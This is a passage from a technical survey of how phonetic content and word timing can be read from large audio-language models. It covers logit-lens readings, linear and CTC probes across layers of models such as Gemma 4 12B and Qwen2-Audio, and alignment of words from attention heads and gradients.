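The logit lens is harder to justify at audio positions, because LALMs are not directly trained to make the states there match the output vocabulary. *From Attention to Semantics* (Sun, Lv and colleagues, 2026) reports that applying the lens at these positions often produces incoherent text, including Chinese words in English contexts.

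*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) measures the share of word pieces from the lens that also occur in the transcript. For Ultravox, an LALM based on Meta's Llama, the share was 0.1% at layer 12, 15% at layer 24 and 34% at layer 31. For Qwen2-Audio, it peaked at 23% at layer 28. The two models' figures aren't strictly comparable, because Billa read only the audio positions in Ultravox but all positions in Qwen2-Audio.

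Billa also trained a linear probe to spell out the transcript from the same models' states. In Qwen2-Audio, the probe recovered about half of the characters at every layer tested from 0 to 20, while no more than 4% of the word pieces from the logit lens at those layers were in the transcript. A poor logit lens result is therefore weak evidence that a layer lacks information about the words.

The text that does appear can be plausible but wrong. For a recording containing "House of Commons on April 27th 1992", the lens on Ultravox gave "the House of Commons in July". At layer 31, the top of the model, the lens comes close to ordinary next-word prediction, so some of this text may be a guess at how the sentence continues.

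To test how useful the text was, Billa gave it to a separate copy of Llama and compared the answers with Ultravox's. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the two scored 0.94 for sorting news by topic and 0.14 for judging sentiment. A few correct keywords are enough to identify a topic, but sentiment can depend on a single "not". A phonetic reading would need far more detail than either task.

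*Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) applied the lens to the audio positions of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni. Meaningful words appeared mainly in the last five layers. Names of sound sources, such as "drill" and "horse", appeared most consistently. Actions such as "drilling" appeared less consistently, and words for qualities of a sound were rare. The lens is therefore unlikely to show whether an l was dark or plain, even if the state contains that information.

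### Changing only the sound

In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to Qwen3-Omni, whose language model has 48 layers and a vocabulary of 152,064 word pieces. They report that the answer to a question about a recording becomes readable at the audio positions in the middle layers before the model writes anything.

The main test used 140 clips with multiple-choice questions. Each answer option's score was the best rank that its first word piece reached at any audio position in a group of layers. The option with the best score counted as the lens's answer.

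They then kept the written question and options the same and gave the model the real clip, a different clip from the same category, or silence. The audio came before the text, so the written options could not have affected the states at audio positions. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent, where chance is 25.

| Layers | Real clip | Different clip | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 41.0 | 31.8 | 38.0 |
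| Middle | 40.0 | 32.2 | 21.8 |
| Late | 48.9 | 26.3 | 34.7 |

Accuracy was 18 percentage points higher with the real clip than with silence in the middle layers, which Fan and colleagues emphasise, and 3 points higher in the early layers. The gap grew because accuracy with silence fell, while accuracy with the real clip hardly changed. Silence also produced fewer audio positions, which gave the right word fewer chances to rank well.

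The different clip is a fairer control because it filled almost as many positions as the real one (44 on average, compared with 48). The real clip's advantage over it was 8 points in the middle layers and 23 in the late ones. Fan and colleagues report both comparisons, which together are good evidence that the sound affects which words appear, but weaker evidence that the middle layers are special.

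One clip contained a question about which president was forced to resign. When asked to transcribe it, the model produced almost nothing intelligible. Yet among the vocabulary matches for the audio, "water" and "gate" ranked first at neighbouring positions, and "scandal", "president" and "Nixon" also ranked first. Fan and colleagues describe this as a hidden chain of reasoning from the event to the person.

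A more mundane explanation is that the speaker said some of these words and the model detected them but didn't transcribe them. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a failed transcription doesn't prove the words were never spoken. A careful human transcript of the clip could show whether they were.

There are also many words from which to pick a story. Another of their clips, about the Kennedy assassination, has 34 audio positions, which gives 748 hidden states across the 22 middle layers. Taking the top eight words for each state produces nearly 6,000 words. The researchers chose the seven clips in their table of examples by hand, and typical clips are less clear. Across the main test, the correct answer's median rank was 2,297 with the real audio, so someone scanning the top few words would usually not see it.

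In ten clips, the concept behind the correct answer appeared in 1% to 34% of the middle-layer states at audio positions, while ten unrelated words such as "banana" and "umbrella" appeared in 0.12%. This rules out pure noise, where any word turns up everywhere, but not loose association. A clip about politics might bring up "scandal" whether or not there was one. Comparing the Nixon clip with recordings about other presidents would be a harder test.

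Readings in unexpected languages can also be meaningful, and counting only English matches would miss them. Although the inputs were in English, 38.5% of the top readings that formed real words were Chinese. The Chinese word for "music" was the top reading at some point in 30% of the music clips, compared with 6% of the others.

### Better references, and words that sound alike

Much of the apparent nonsense may come from comparing states with the wrong vectors. The two standard tables hold one fixed vector per word piece, but a language model's middle-layer states depend on context. Krojer and colleagues therefore ran millions of image captions through the language model, stored the states of the words, and looked for the stored states nearest to the state at each image position. Across 15 models for images, this gave interpretable descriptions for 68% of positions, compared with 32% for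 the embedding table and 24% for the logit lens.

Sun and colleagues adapted the method to three LALMs, using captions that describe sounds. For 55% to 64% of the states they tested at audio positions, at least one of the five nearest neighbours came from a caption describing the right kind of sound. With silent input or shuffled labels, the figure was 3% to 9%. The states therefore held much more readable information than direct lookups suggest. But the search can return only the kinds of descriptions found in the captions, such as barking dogs or running water, so this version is no better suited to phones.

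Matching to stored states can also go wrong in its own way, as Krojer and colleagues described in a note added in November 2026. A few stored states, called "hub" neighbours, were nearest to most image positions regardless of the picture. They removed the problem by putting every dimension on a common scale. For any of these methods, it would be sensible to check whether the same few words keep appearing for unrelated recordings.

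The clearest traces of pronunciation come from a related kind of model, trained on sequences that switch between speech and text. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (Sternberg, Maimon and Adi, 2026) examines these models, which differ from typical LALMs because they can generate speech as well as text. For the spoken word "white", the logit lens first gave "why". "Pakistan" began as "pack", and "lime" began as "lie" and was sometimes read as "line". These mistakes follow the sound of the word, which suggests that the states hold partial pronunciations. The lens can show these only when the fragment resembles a word. Sternberg and colleagues present these cases as exploratory observations.

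They also compared three methods on the same speech positions. A word counted as found if it was among the top ten candidates at any layer and any position within the word.

| Recordings | Logit lens | Nearest text state | Trained linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short synthetic prompts | 62% | 68% | 88% |
| Natural speech | 72% | 40% | 89% |

Which of the two training-free methods found more words depended on the recordings, but the trained probe found the most in both cases. The logit lens's results also depended heavily on how the model was trained. It found 49% of words in a model trained on sequences that mixed speech and text, but only 4% in a similar model trained on speech and text separately. Sternberg and colleagues did not run the trained probe on the second model, so that model's states may still have held the words in a form that didn't match its vocabulary.

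## Can trained probes find speech sounds inside the language model?

Matching states to the vocabulary can return only words and pieces of words. To read phones, a researcher has to train a probe on the language model's layers, which requires knowing which sound each state should represent. In Gemma 4 12B, this is fairly easy to work out because the model has no encoder and cuts the waveform into fixed 40-millisecond pieces. Rahul and colleagues applied the probing method used on encoders to this model. They could read phones well in a band of layers about a fifth of the way up, but hardly at all near the top.

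### The encoder recipe without an encoder

Rahul and colleagues ran the 4,620 recordings in TIMIT's training set through the base version of the model, without a prompt, and labelled each audio position with its main phone. They probed the embedding, which is the output of the linear projection, and each of the 48 layers above it.

Before processing the other recordings, they checked that the number of audio positions in the first one matched its length. A correct count doesn't rule out every misalignment, but the pitch and loudness probes provide a second check. Their targets come from the same stretches of audio, so these probes could hardly have scored as well as they did if the labels had been badly misaligned.

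For the phone probes, Rahul and colleagues sampled up to 80,000 positions. They used the same sample and the same split of speakers at every layer, so differences between layers can't come from some layers getting easier examples. They rescaled each of the 3,840 numbers in a state to a mean of zero and a variance of one, using only the training speakers to calculate the scaling. They also ran the shuffled-label control at every layer, so each score can be compared with a control score from the same layer.

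### Where each property is readable

The table gives the main results. R² is the share of the variation in pitch or loudness that the probe explains. The baseline always predicts the average value or the most common label.

| Property | Measure | Best score | Best layer | Layers within 5% of best | Last layer | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | R² | 0.93 | 4 | 3–4 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Loudness | R² | 0.94 | 5 | 2–7 | 0.03 | 0 |
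| Speaker | accuracy | 99.7% | 6 | 3–8 | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Voicing | macro-F1 | 0.87 | 7 | 2–13 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Dialect region | macro-F1 | 0.25 | 10 | 8–10 | – | 0.03 |
| Phone | macro-F1 | 0.65 | 11 | 8–11 | 0.08 | 0.003 |
| Word onset | macro-F1 | 0.76 | 11 | 8–12 | – | 0.47 |

The phone probe scored 0.04 at the embedding, not far above its shuffled control, which scored 0.016. It reached 0.65 at layer 11, then fell to 0.13 by layer 24 and 0.08 at layer 48.

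The low score at the embedding can't mean that the phones are missing, since the projection is wide enough to keep every sample. It shows how little a linear probe can do with raw sound. If you flip a vowel's waveform upside down, so that every sample changes sign, it sounds the same. But if $A$ is the projection and $W$ holds the probe's weights, then

$$WA(-x) = -\,WAx$$

and whatever counted as evidence for the vowel now counts against it. A linear probe therefore can't recognise a vowel from its samples, however clear the recording is. Something nonlinear has to come first, such as measuring the energy in each frequency band, and the language model's early layers apparently do work of this kind. Attention also brings in the preceding sounds. The rise from 0.04 to 0.65 combines both effects, and Rahul and colleagues did not separate them. Running each 40-millisecond piece through the model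 alone would show how far it gets without context.

The peaks follow an order also seen in encoder-only models. Rahul and colleagues treat this order as approximate, because several properties have broad plateaus and small fluctuations could move a peak by a layer or two.

A new word often begins with an abrupt change in the sound, so a probe for word onsets could score well by detecting any such change. Rahul and colleagues therefore trained another probe to distinguish the starts of words from phone changes *inside* words. It scored 0.85 at layer 11, against a baseline of 0.43. The states must contain more than a signal that the sound has changed, though the probe could be relying on stress or on which phones usually begin English words.

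The later layers lose some kinds of information faster than others. The probe for speaker identity falls almost to chance by layer 24, where it is right 1.6% of the time, while the probe for the speaker's recorded sex stays within 5% of its best score up to layer 33. *Beyond the Transcript* (2026) gives some independent support for a decline in the middle of this model, since its probes for pitch, accent and the stressed word all got worse between layers 10 and 25.

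These results come from one model and one collection of clean, read American English. Conversation, background noise or another language might give different curves. TIMIT has been available since 1993, so some of it may have been in Gemma's training data. Because the probes are linear, the low scores in the upper layers are only a lower limit on the phone information there.

The results also don't show how much fine detail the states hold. TIMIT has a separate label for the quick tap in an American "butter", but none for the dark l in "tell". The closest test of such detail was for dialect region, and it had the weakest result. That may be due more to TIMIT's eight broad regions, and to how little accent a short read sentence reveals, than to Gemma.

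### Why the last layer is a poor place to look

Researchers who work with encoders often probe only the last layer, as Bharadwaj and colleagues do in PRiSM's representation probe. For some encoders, this loses little information. According to *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025), the final layers of HuBERT and WavLM encode phonetic content best. In the probes by Tanibata and colleagues, even wav2vec 2.0's last layer reached more than four fifths of the best layer's score. In Gemma 4 12B, however, the last layer reaches only about an eighth of the best layer's score. Someone who probed only that layer would probably conclude that the model encodes almost nothing about speech sounds.

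Part of the explanation lies in how a language model passes information along. The state at position $p$ and layer $\ell$ depends only on states from the layer below:

$$h_p^{(\ell)} = F_\ell\big(h_1^{(\ell-1)}, \dots, h_p^{(\ell-1)}\big)$$

In a 48-layer model, a word of the answer can draw on audio states only up to layer 47. The layer-48 states at audio positions feed only the output layer at those positions, where the model generates no text. If the training loss covers only the answer, as it does for SALMONN-2, it does not train these states to hold any information. HuBERT's masked prediction, by contrast, directly uses the last-layer state at each masked position.

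This accounts for the last layer, but most of the fall in Gemma happens by layer 24, and Rahul and colleagues did not test why. The model may have replaced sounds with words, moved the evidence to later positions, or stored it in a form that a linear probe misses. Training a probe for words on the same states would test the first explanation, and shifting the phone labels by a few positions would test the second.

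The speech-and-text models that Sternberg and colleagues studied show that the top layers can follow the output format. In one 28-layer model, they used the logit lens to measure the total probability given to text and to speech units at speech positions. Speech units dominated up to about layer 2, text from there to about layer 25, and speech units again in the last few layers, because this model has to continue in speech. Even so, the identity of the spoken word was most readable in the middle layers and less so near the output.

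No single layer is the best one to probe in every model. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) describes probes for the meaning of spoken commands in Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio. Their accuracy stayed low up to layer 6, jumped at layer 7 and declined from layer 15. Those probes used one averaged vector per recording and tested meaning, so accuracy for phones may well peak at a different layer in the same models, and it is safest to probe every layer.

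The result can also depend on how much data the probe gets. Muller and Roberts (2026), in *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR*, trained phone probes on two encoders, one from Whisper-small and one from Qwen3-ASR, a speech recogniser in which an encoder feeds a language model. They used Mandarin recordings of people with dysarthria, which weakens control of the speech muscles.

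When the probe was trained on 6,200 recordings, its phone error rose by 6.6 percentage points between Whisper-small's best layer and its last. With 33,617 recordings, it rose by only 2.1 points, but the larger set also meant more training steps, so either could explain the difference. An apparent loss of phones near the top of a network can therefore be partly due to an undertrained probe. Gemma's fall looks far too large for undertraining to explain fully, but rerunning the probes on a few of its upper layers with more data would be an easy check.

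Muller and Roberts also found that the layers where phones are most readable are not always the best ones to fine-tune. In both encoders, phones were most readable between 83% and 92% of the way up, on the Mandarin recordings and on a second set in English. On the Mandarin recordings, Qwen3-ASR did best with the top third of its layers fine-tuned, while Whisper-small did best with all its layers adapted. Neither model did best with the top third on the English recordings.

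### Reading a transcript without time labels

Labelling positions one by one gets harder as each vector covers more time. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) avoids the problem because it needs only the order of the sounds.

Suppose "tell" spans six vectors, and the probe can output t, ɛ, l or a blank at each. Of the 4,096 possible output sequences, 84 reduce to t-ɛ-l after repeats are merged and blanks removed, including "t ɛ ɛ l l l" and "blank t blank ɛ l blank". Training raises the total probability of these 84 sequences. The researcher doesn't have to specify which vector contains the l, and the method still works if evidence for the l appears one position late, as it might in a language model that can't use later positions.

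CTC still requires the sounds to appear in the right order, so it would fail on an encoder that reversed time. It also requires at least as many vectors as output symbols, because each vector yields at most one symbol.

Each vector in Qwen3-ASR covers about 77 milliseconds, and Muller and Roberts found that 49.4% of the phones in their recordings were shorter than that. They dropped the question of whether each vector contains a phone boundary, because the answer would have reflected the spacing of the vectors more than the model. They could still use the CTC probe, because 99.9% of the recordings had enough vectors for their symbols.

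A CTC probe can also benefit from reading the padded silence after the speech. When Muller and Roberts included this padding for Whisper-small, their probe's phone error at the best layer fell from 88% to 54% in a test with few recordings. They suggest that attention had copied speech information into the padding, but they did not test this. Discarding the padding is right for a probe with time labels, but here it seems to remove useful information.

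Billa trained CTC probes inside two large audio-language models (LALMs), Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox, with Whisper's encoder as a comparison. Each probe was a single linear classifier that output letters. Billa kept a fifth of the 1,000 recordings for testing and scored each probe by one minus its character error rate, which is roughly the share of the transcript's characters it got right.

| Layer | Qwen2-Audio | Ultravox | Whisper's encoder |
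|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| 16 | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 24 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 31 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

Billa concludes that Qwen2-Audio's encoder acts like a speech recogniser, producing states from which the text can already be read, while Ultravox transcribes speech throughout the language model. Qwen2-Audio's curve fits Billa's account of that model, because letters are already as readable as they get when the audio enters the language model and become less readable only in the upper layers.

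The evidence for Ultravox is weaker. Whisper's own encoder never scores above 0.26 on this probe, although Whisper's decoder can write accurate transcripts from its output. States can therefore score low and still contain nearly everything needed for a transcript. The rise in Ultravox from 0.03 to 0.20 could mean that the language model is identifying the words, or only that it is converting them into a form this probe can read.

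Ultravox's scores may also be low because it has too few vectors. CTC needs 17 positions to spell "Tell me the time", one for each of the 16 characters, including spaces, and one to separate the two l's. At 40 milliseconds per vector, as in Qwen2-Audio, two seconds of audio provide 50 positions. At 160 milliseconds, they would provide only 12 or 13, too few to spell the sentence. If Ultravox's vectors cover that much time, its scores would be low at every layer regardless of what the states contain.

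Billa's second probe avoids this limit by ignoring order. It uses linear regression to predict how often each letter occurs in the transcript. In Ultravox it explains 7% of the variation at layer 0, 16% at layer 16 and 12% at layer 31. The result still improves from layer 0 to layer 31, but of the layers shown, the middle one is best instead of the top one, so the two probes give different results for where the text is clearest.

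Letters are also a poor substitute for phones. Writing the second l in "tell" requires knowing how the word is spelled, so a letter probe scores higher on states that already represent words, and it does not measure how the speaker pronounced the l. The same method could use phones as the targets, as Muller and Roberts did with their encoders.

Some systems use a CTC readout as their normal way of producing text. *Pruned CTC for Memory-Efficient Large-Vocabulary ASR Training* (2026) describes LLM-CTC, which adapts a language model to transcribe speech directly from its internal positions. One version produces its output from the audio positions, each of which has received only the speech up to that point. Another adds a second set of positions after the recording, each of which can attend to all of it.

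LLM-CTC trains the language model for the task, so its results don't show what an unmodified model contains. But the second version suggests a way around the lack of look-ahead. A researcher could feed a frozen model the same recording twice and probe the second copy, where every position has access to the whole sentence. A repeated recording is an unusual input, though, and might change the states in other ways.

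### Which part of the model did the phonetic work?

Because Gemma 4 12B has no encoder, the processing that made phones readable to probes by layer 11 must have happened inside the language model. In an LALM with an encoder, the same curve would leave unclear whether the encoder or the language model did this processing, since the probes by Ògúnrèmí and colleagues already identified 84% of phones at the output of Qwen2-Audio's encoder.

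An obvious remedy is to probe the encoder too. In Qwen3-ASR, Muller and Roberts measured a phone error of 71% at the encoder's input, 47% halfway up and 33% at layer 21 of 24. Much of the separation of speech sounds therefore happens before the language model receives anything. *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for probes of how much pain a speaker is in. When speakers stated their pain in words, accuracy rose almost to its maximum inside the encoder and stayed there through the language model. When only the voice conveyed the pain, accuracy was highest in the first encoder blocks and declined after that.

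Probing only the encoder can show that a distinction between speech sounds was available to the rest of the model. It doesn't show whether the adapter blurs that distinction, or whether the language model sharpens it again or uses it at all.

Results from a powerful probe are also harder to interpret, because the probe can learn to recognise speech sounds itself. In *How Far Can the Gemma 4 Speech Encoder Go*, Abdelkhalik (2026) trained a CTC reader to write Arabic letters from several layers of Gemma 4 E2B's frozen speech encoder. On a set of Emirati speech, the reader got 19.9% of characters wrong, about the same as a dedicated Arabic recogniser with 2 billion parameters (20.4%), but it got 62.8% of words wrong, compared with the recogniser's 48.4%.

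The encoder's states clearly contain most of what is needed to spell the speech. But the reader has six Transformer layers and 22.6 million parameters, about a hundred times as many as one of the phone probes on Gemma 4 12B. It might have worked out the letters from much rawer acoustic information, so the result doesn't show that the encoder had already separated the sounds.

Abdelkhalik also tried correcting the reader's output with a simple model of which Arabic words tend to follow one another. The word error rate fell to 54.6%, but the character error rate rose to 21.3% because the correction sometimes replaced a correctly spelled dialect word with a more common one. This kind of correction is therefore a poor choice for anyone who wants a record of the pronunciation.

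Fitting the same simple probe at every stage is a better way to tell how much each component contributes. *Where Does the Sound Go?* does this for models that pair various frozen encoders with the same 4-billion-parameter language model, using linear probes at five points each in the encoder, adapter and language model. On tasks other than transcription, probe accuracy generally rose between the encoder and the adapter, and most of that gain lasted through the language model.

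Comparing the five encoders is more useful for finding where phonetic processing happens. Two were versions of Whisper, and the other three came from audio codecs, which learn to compress a recording so that a decoder can rebuild it. A linear probe on the output of Whisper-small's encoder identified 98% of spoken command words. Linear probes on the codec encoders identified between 25% and 49%.

A codec has to keep enough detail to rebuild the sound, so most of the words the probe missed were probably present in a form it couldn't detect. The complete models did much better than the probe results would suggest. With a codec called DAC-VAE, the probe identified 35% of the command words, but the trained model got only about 20% of words wrong when transcribing other recordings. The tests differ in material and difficulty, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough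 to suggest that the adapter and language model did much of the phonetic processing that Whisper's encoder would otherwise have done. None of these probes used phone labels, so it's unclear how that processing was split between the adapter and the language model.

Phone probes on the Gemma 4 family could test this. E2B's encoder also produces one vector every 40 milliseconds, so the TIMIT labels made for the 12-billion-parameter model should need little change. If E2B's encoder does most of the phone recognition, a linear phone probe on its language model should score well at the embedding, where the larger model scored 0.04. The models' different sizes would complicate the comparison, but a gap at the first step would be hard to explain by size alone.

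## How can the timing of words be recovered?

Given a recording and its transcript, a forced aligner can find the time of every word without using the LALM. Those times are enough to label states for a probe. But the aligner can't show which part of the recording the LALM used to generate a word, and it can't help when the LALM generates a word the speaker never said, which is when researchers most want to know where the model's answer came from. For these purposes, the timing has to come from the model. Researchers have tried asking the model for it, reading it from attention, computing it from gradients, and training models to report it.

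The usual measure of timing accuracy is word-boundary error, the average distance between predicted and true word starts and ends. The Montreal Forced Aligner misses TIMIT's hand-marked boundaries by about 19 milliseconds. Zolkepli (2026), in *Where Words Begin and End*, cites a study in which four people marked the word boundaries in Buckeye, a corpus of conversational English, and differed by 26 milliseconds on average. According to *FuseAlign* (2026), an error of tens of milliseconds can clip part of a consonant, and one of a few hundred can put the boundary in the next word.

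### Asking for timestamps

An and colleagues asked seven LALMs questions such as "When does the 1st occurrence of the word 'much' occur?" about audiobook recordings from LibriSpeech. They took the correct times from the Montreal Forced Aligner.

| Model | Answers within 40 ms | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.8% | 0.28 s |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 1.4% | 1.82 s |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 1.1% | 2.17 s |
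| Voxtral 3B | 1.1% | 2.52 s |
| Voxtral 24B | 0.5% | 2.12 s |
| GPT-4o Audio | 0.5% | 2.42 s |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 0.2% | 2.59 s |

In a ten-second recording, a random guess has about a 0.8% chance of falling within 40 milliseconds of the right time, so six of the seven models did little or no better than guessing. Gemini clearly did better, but its average error was still large enough that its timestamps could fall on a neighbouring word.

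Newer models also struggle with timing. *AVTrace* (2026) tests how well they time brief events in clips with sound and video. Qwen3-Omni came within half a second in 25.3% of cases and the small Gemma 4 E4B in 15.0%. These events aren't words, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those for LibriSpeech, but the tolerance is more than ten times as wide.

A model may give a bad timestamp because it has no information about timing, or only because it can't express that information in numbers. Shin (2026), in *Heard But Not Said*, separated these possibilities for music. Shin asked models for the start and end times of passages described in words, such as "only piano and bass are playing". All six models that could take a whole track scored no better than always guessing the most common location. Four of them mostly gave the same answer after Shin cut the track into two-second pieces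 and shuffled them.

Shin then gave the models short segments, asked whether each matched the description, and subtracted the model's score for "no" from its score for "yes". Ranking the segments by this difference beat the fixed guess for all seven models. The models could recognise the passage when given it, but this doesn't show that they could find it in the full track, because Shin's program did the searching. None of these studies included the same test with words.

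### Reading the time from attention

A more direct method uses attention. When Whisper's decoder writes a word piece, each of its attention heads (the parallel sets of attention weights in a layer) spreads weights over the encoder's vectors, one for every 20 milliseconds of audio. If a head puts most of its weight on the sound of the word being written, the position of that weight shows when the word was spoken.

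In an LALM, a text position's attention weights cover both text and audio. *DOA* (2026), which uses attention to decide when a live translation system has received enough audio, keeps only the weights on audio positions. For each word piece, it then selects the audio position with the largest weight.

That rule can put words in the wrong order. Here is an invented matrix for the last three words of "Tell me the time", with 80 milliseconds per column:

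| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| me | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| the | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| time | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The largest weights put "me" at column 1, "the" at column 6 and "time" at column 5, so "the" comes after "time". Dynamic programming avoids this by searching only for paths that keep the words in order. Suppose every column must belong to one word and every word must get at least one column. If $a_{i,j}$ is the weight in row $i$ and column $j$, the best total for any path that reaches that cell is

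$$Q_{i,j} = a_{i,j} + \max(Q_{i,j-1},\ Q_{i-1,j-1})$$

The first option in the brackets stays on the same word and the second moves on to the next. Filling in the table from left to right gives:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| me | **0.40** | **0.70** | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| the | – | 0.50 | **0.95** | 1.10 | 1.15 | 1.55 |
| time | – | – | 0.55 | **1.15** | **1.50** | **1.80** |

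The best complete path has a total of 1.80. Tracing it back from the last cell gives the cells in bold, which place "me" from 0 to 160 milliseconds, "the" from 160 to 240, and "time" from 240 to 480. The large weight on "the" in column 6 no longer matters, because using it would leave no column for "time".

Some practical aligners add states for silence, so that a pause doesn't have to belong to a word. A path like this one can place boundaries only at the edges of columns. With 80-millisecond columns, the nearest edge would be 20 milliseconds from the true boundary on average.

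### Finding the right heads

The method depends on choosing heads whose weights follow the speech. In *Whisper Has an Internal Word Aligner*, Yeh, Meng and Tang (2025) searched for such heads in the medium-sized Whisper, whose decoder has 384 heads. For each TIMIT recording, they used the true word times to find the single best head. They scored it by F1, counting a word as correct if its identity was right and its predicted end time was within 50 milliseconds of the true end time.

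The best attention heads scored 76.0 with Whisper's normal word pieces. When Yeh and colleagues fed the decoder the same transcript one character at a time, the score rose to 90.4, close to the Montreal Forced Aligner's 91.0. They suggest that characters help because each one covers less sound, which makes the attention sharper.

These figures overstate how well the method works, because a head picked as the best of 384 after seeing the answers will sometimes have scored best by chance. But with characters, the best head was one of the same 20 for 95% of the recordings, and chance alone would have spread the best heads more widely. Whisper wasn't trained to predict word times, so the link between words and moments in the audio seems to have formed because it helps with transcription.

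To choose heads without knowing the answers, Yeh and colleagues scored each head's attention matrix $A$ by how concentrated its weights are:

$$s(A) = \sum_k \lVert A_{k,\cdot} \rVert_2 + \sum_t \lVert A_{\cdot,t} \rVert_2$$

The first sum runs over rows and the second over columns. A row that spreads its weight evenly over four positions has a norm of 0.5, and a row that puts all its weight on one position has a norm of 1. Averaging the ten highest-scoring heads for each recording gave an F1 of 80.7. Using only the top head gave 35.2, because a head can focus sharply on the wrong place. Averaging all 384 heads gave 42.4. Whisper's own fixed set of heads, used with word pieces, gave 41.2.

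The same sensitivity may explain two results for LALMs that seem to conflict. Shin averaged attention over every head in the last third of the layers, and the average located musical passages no better than chance. In *When Sounds Turn Heads*, Woo, Jeong and Chung (2026) instead used 23 labelled recordings to pick the eight heads in each model whose attention moved most when the question named a different sound. They also subtracted each head's attention on a silent input, because heads attend to some positions whatever the recording contains.

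Woo and colleagues scored the times by overlap, the time shared by the predicted and true intervals divided by the total time they cover. Reading times from the heads instead of the model's written answers raised overlap from 0.21 to 0.33 for Qwen2.5-Omni and from 0.09 to 0.31 for Audio Flamingo 3. The two studies also used different sounds, so head selection may not account for the whole difference. Both studied music or sound events, whose boundaries are often less precise than those of words.

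### Computing the time from gradients

Attention weights show where a head looks, but one head's weights are only a small part of the computation. A gradient covers all of it, by measuring how much the probability of a word piece would change if the sound at one moment changed slightly. Zeyer, Schlüter and Ney (2026), in *Gradient-Based Speech-to-Text Alignment for Any ASR Model*, applied this idea to sixteen speech models, including three that feed audio into a language model. They define the influence of input frame $x_t$ on word piece $a_s$ as

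$$G_{s,t} = \log \left\lVert \nabla_{x_t} \log p(a_s \mid a_1, \dots, a_{s-1}, x) \right\rVert_2$$

where $x$ is the whole recording. The probability assumes that the model has already written the correct text up to piece $s$. To guarantee this, the researcher supplies the transcript instead of letting the model generate one.

This produces another matrix with a row for each piece of text and a column for each moment, but each column is now a frame of the input. A column stands for the same frame regardless of the adapter's 80-millisecond spacing or any rearrangement inside the encoder, such as the time reversal that Schmitt and colleagues found.

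The values need some adjustment, because gradients don't vanish in silence. Zeyer and colleagues convert each row into log probabilities over time, after adding a term for loudness:

$$G'_{s,t} = \log \mathrm{softmax}_t\big(G_{s,t} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log E_t\big)$$

$E_t$ is the loudness of frame $t$ on a scale from 0 to 1, so quiet frames lose influence. Silence gets a score of its own:

$$\beta_t = \mu_t - \lambda\, z_t\, \sigma_t$$

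Here $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the text scores at that frame, and $z_t$ measures how far the frame's loudness is above or below the recording's average. In a quiet frame $z_t$ is negative, so silence scores higher than the average piece of text. Dynamic programming then finds the ordered path of text and silence with the highest total score. In a test on the small "base" version of Whisper, removing the silence states raised the error from 76 to 138 milliseconds, so accuracy depends on the search as well as the gradients.

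Zeyer and colleagues compared gradients with attention in the same models. For attention, they averaged the eight heads with the lowest error on labelled TIMIT recordings set aside for development. The table gives word-boundary error in milliseconds.

| Model | TIMIT, gradient | TIMIT, attention | Buckeye, gradient | Buckeye, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxtral | 77 | 53 | 74 | 52 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 84 | 68 | 104 | 79 |
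| Canary-Qwen | 90 | 131 | 99 | 211 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 55 | 42 | 53 | 49 |

The Montreal Forced Aligner's error was 19 on TIMIT and 32 on Buckeye. Every large audio-language model had a much larger error, though most of these errors are still much shorter than a typical word.

Attention gave more accurate word times than gradients in Voxtral and Phi-4-Multimodal, but it had the advantage of heads chosen using labelled data. Gradients don't require choosing heads, and they were much more accurate in Canary-Qwen, where even the best attention heads gave poor times. The coarse spacing of audio positions explains only part of the attention error. If word boundaries had to fall on the edges of the 80-millisecond intervals in Voxtral and Phi-4-Multimodal, the spacing would account for about 20 milliseconds of the error.

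Spelling the transcript in characters lowered Voxtral's gradient error on Buckeye from 118 to 74 milliseconds but raised its attention error from 52 to 129. One likely reason for the difference is that the search gives every piece of text at least one column. For attention, each column is one of Voxtral's audio positions. A 240-millisecond "time" has four characters but spans only three positions, so the characters can't all fit. The gradient's columns are much narrower.

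Gradients may be able to recover word timings in LALMs more accurately than the reported figures suggest. In Whisper large-v3, taking the gradient three quarters of the way up the encoder, instead of at the input, cut the TIMIT error from 55 to 33 milliseconds, which is lower than the error from attention. Zeyer and colleagues report this comparison only for Whisper and one other encoder. Voxtral would be a natural model to test next because its encoder is based on Whisper's.

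Most of the computing time goes to a backward pass through the network for every piece of text. For each second of audio, Phi-4-Multimodal needed 26 milliseconds for the forward pass and another 216 for the gradients. That rules the method out for live subtitles, but it's practical for research. At that speed, the gradients for all five hours of TIMIT would take about 65 minutes on one graphics processor.

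The accuracy of word times read from Whisper's attention also depends heavily on the reading method. Chu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *FA-Bench* that Whisper's default word times were about 150 milliseconds early. The large version's attention can place words within 42 milliseconds on average, so someone who trusted the default times might underestimate how precisely Whisper records when words occur.

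### Encoders can run late

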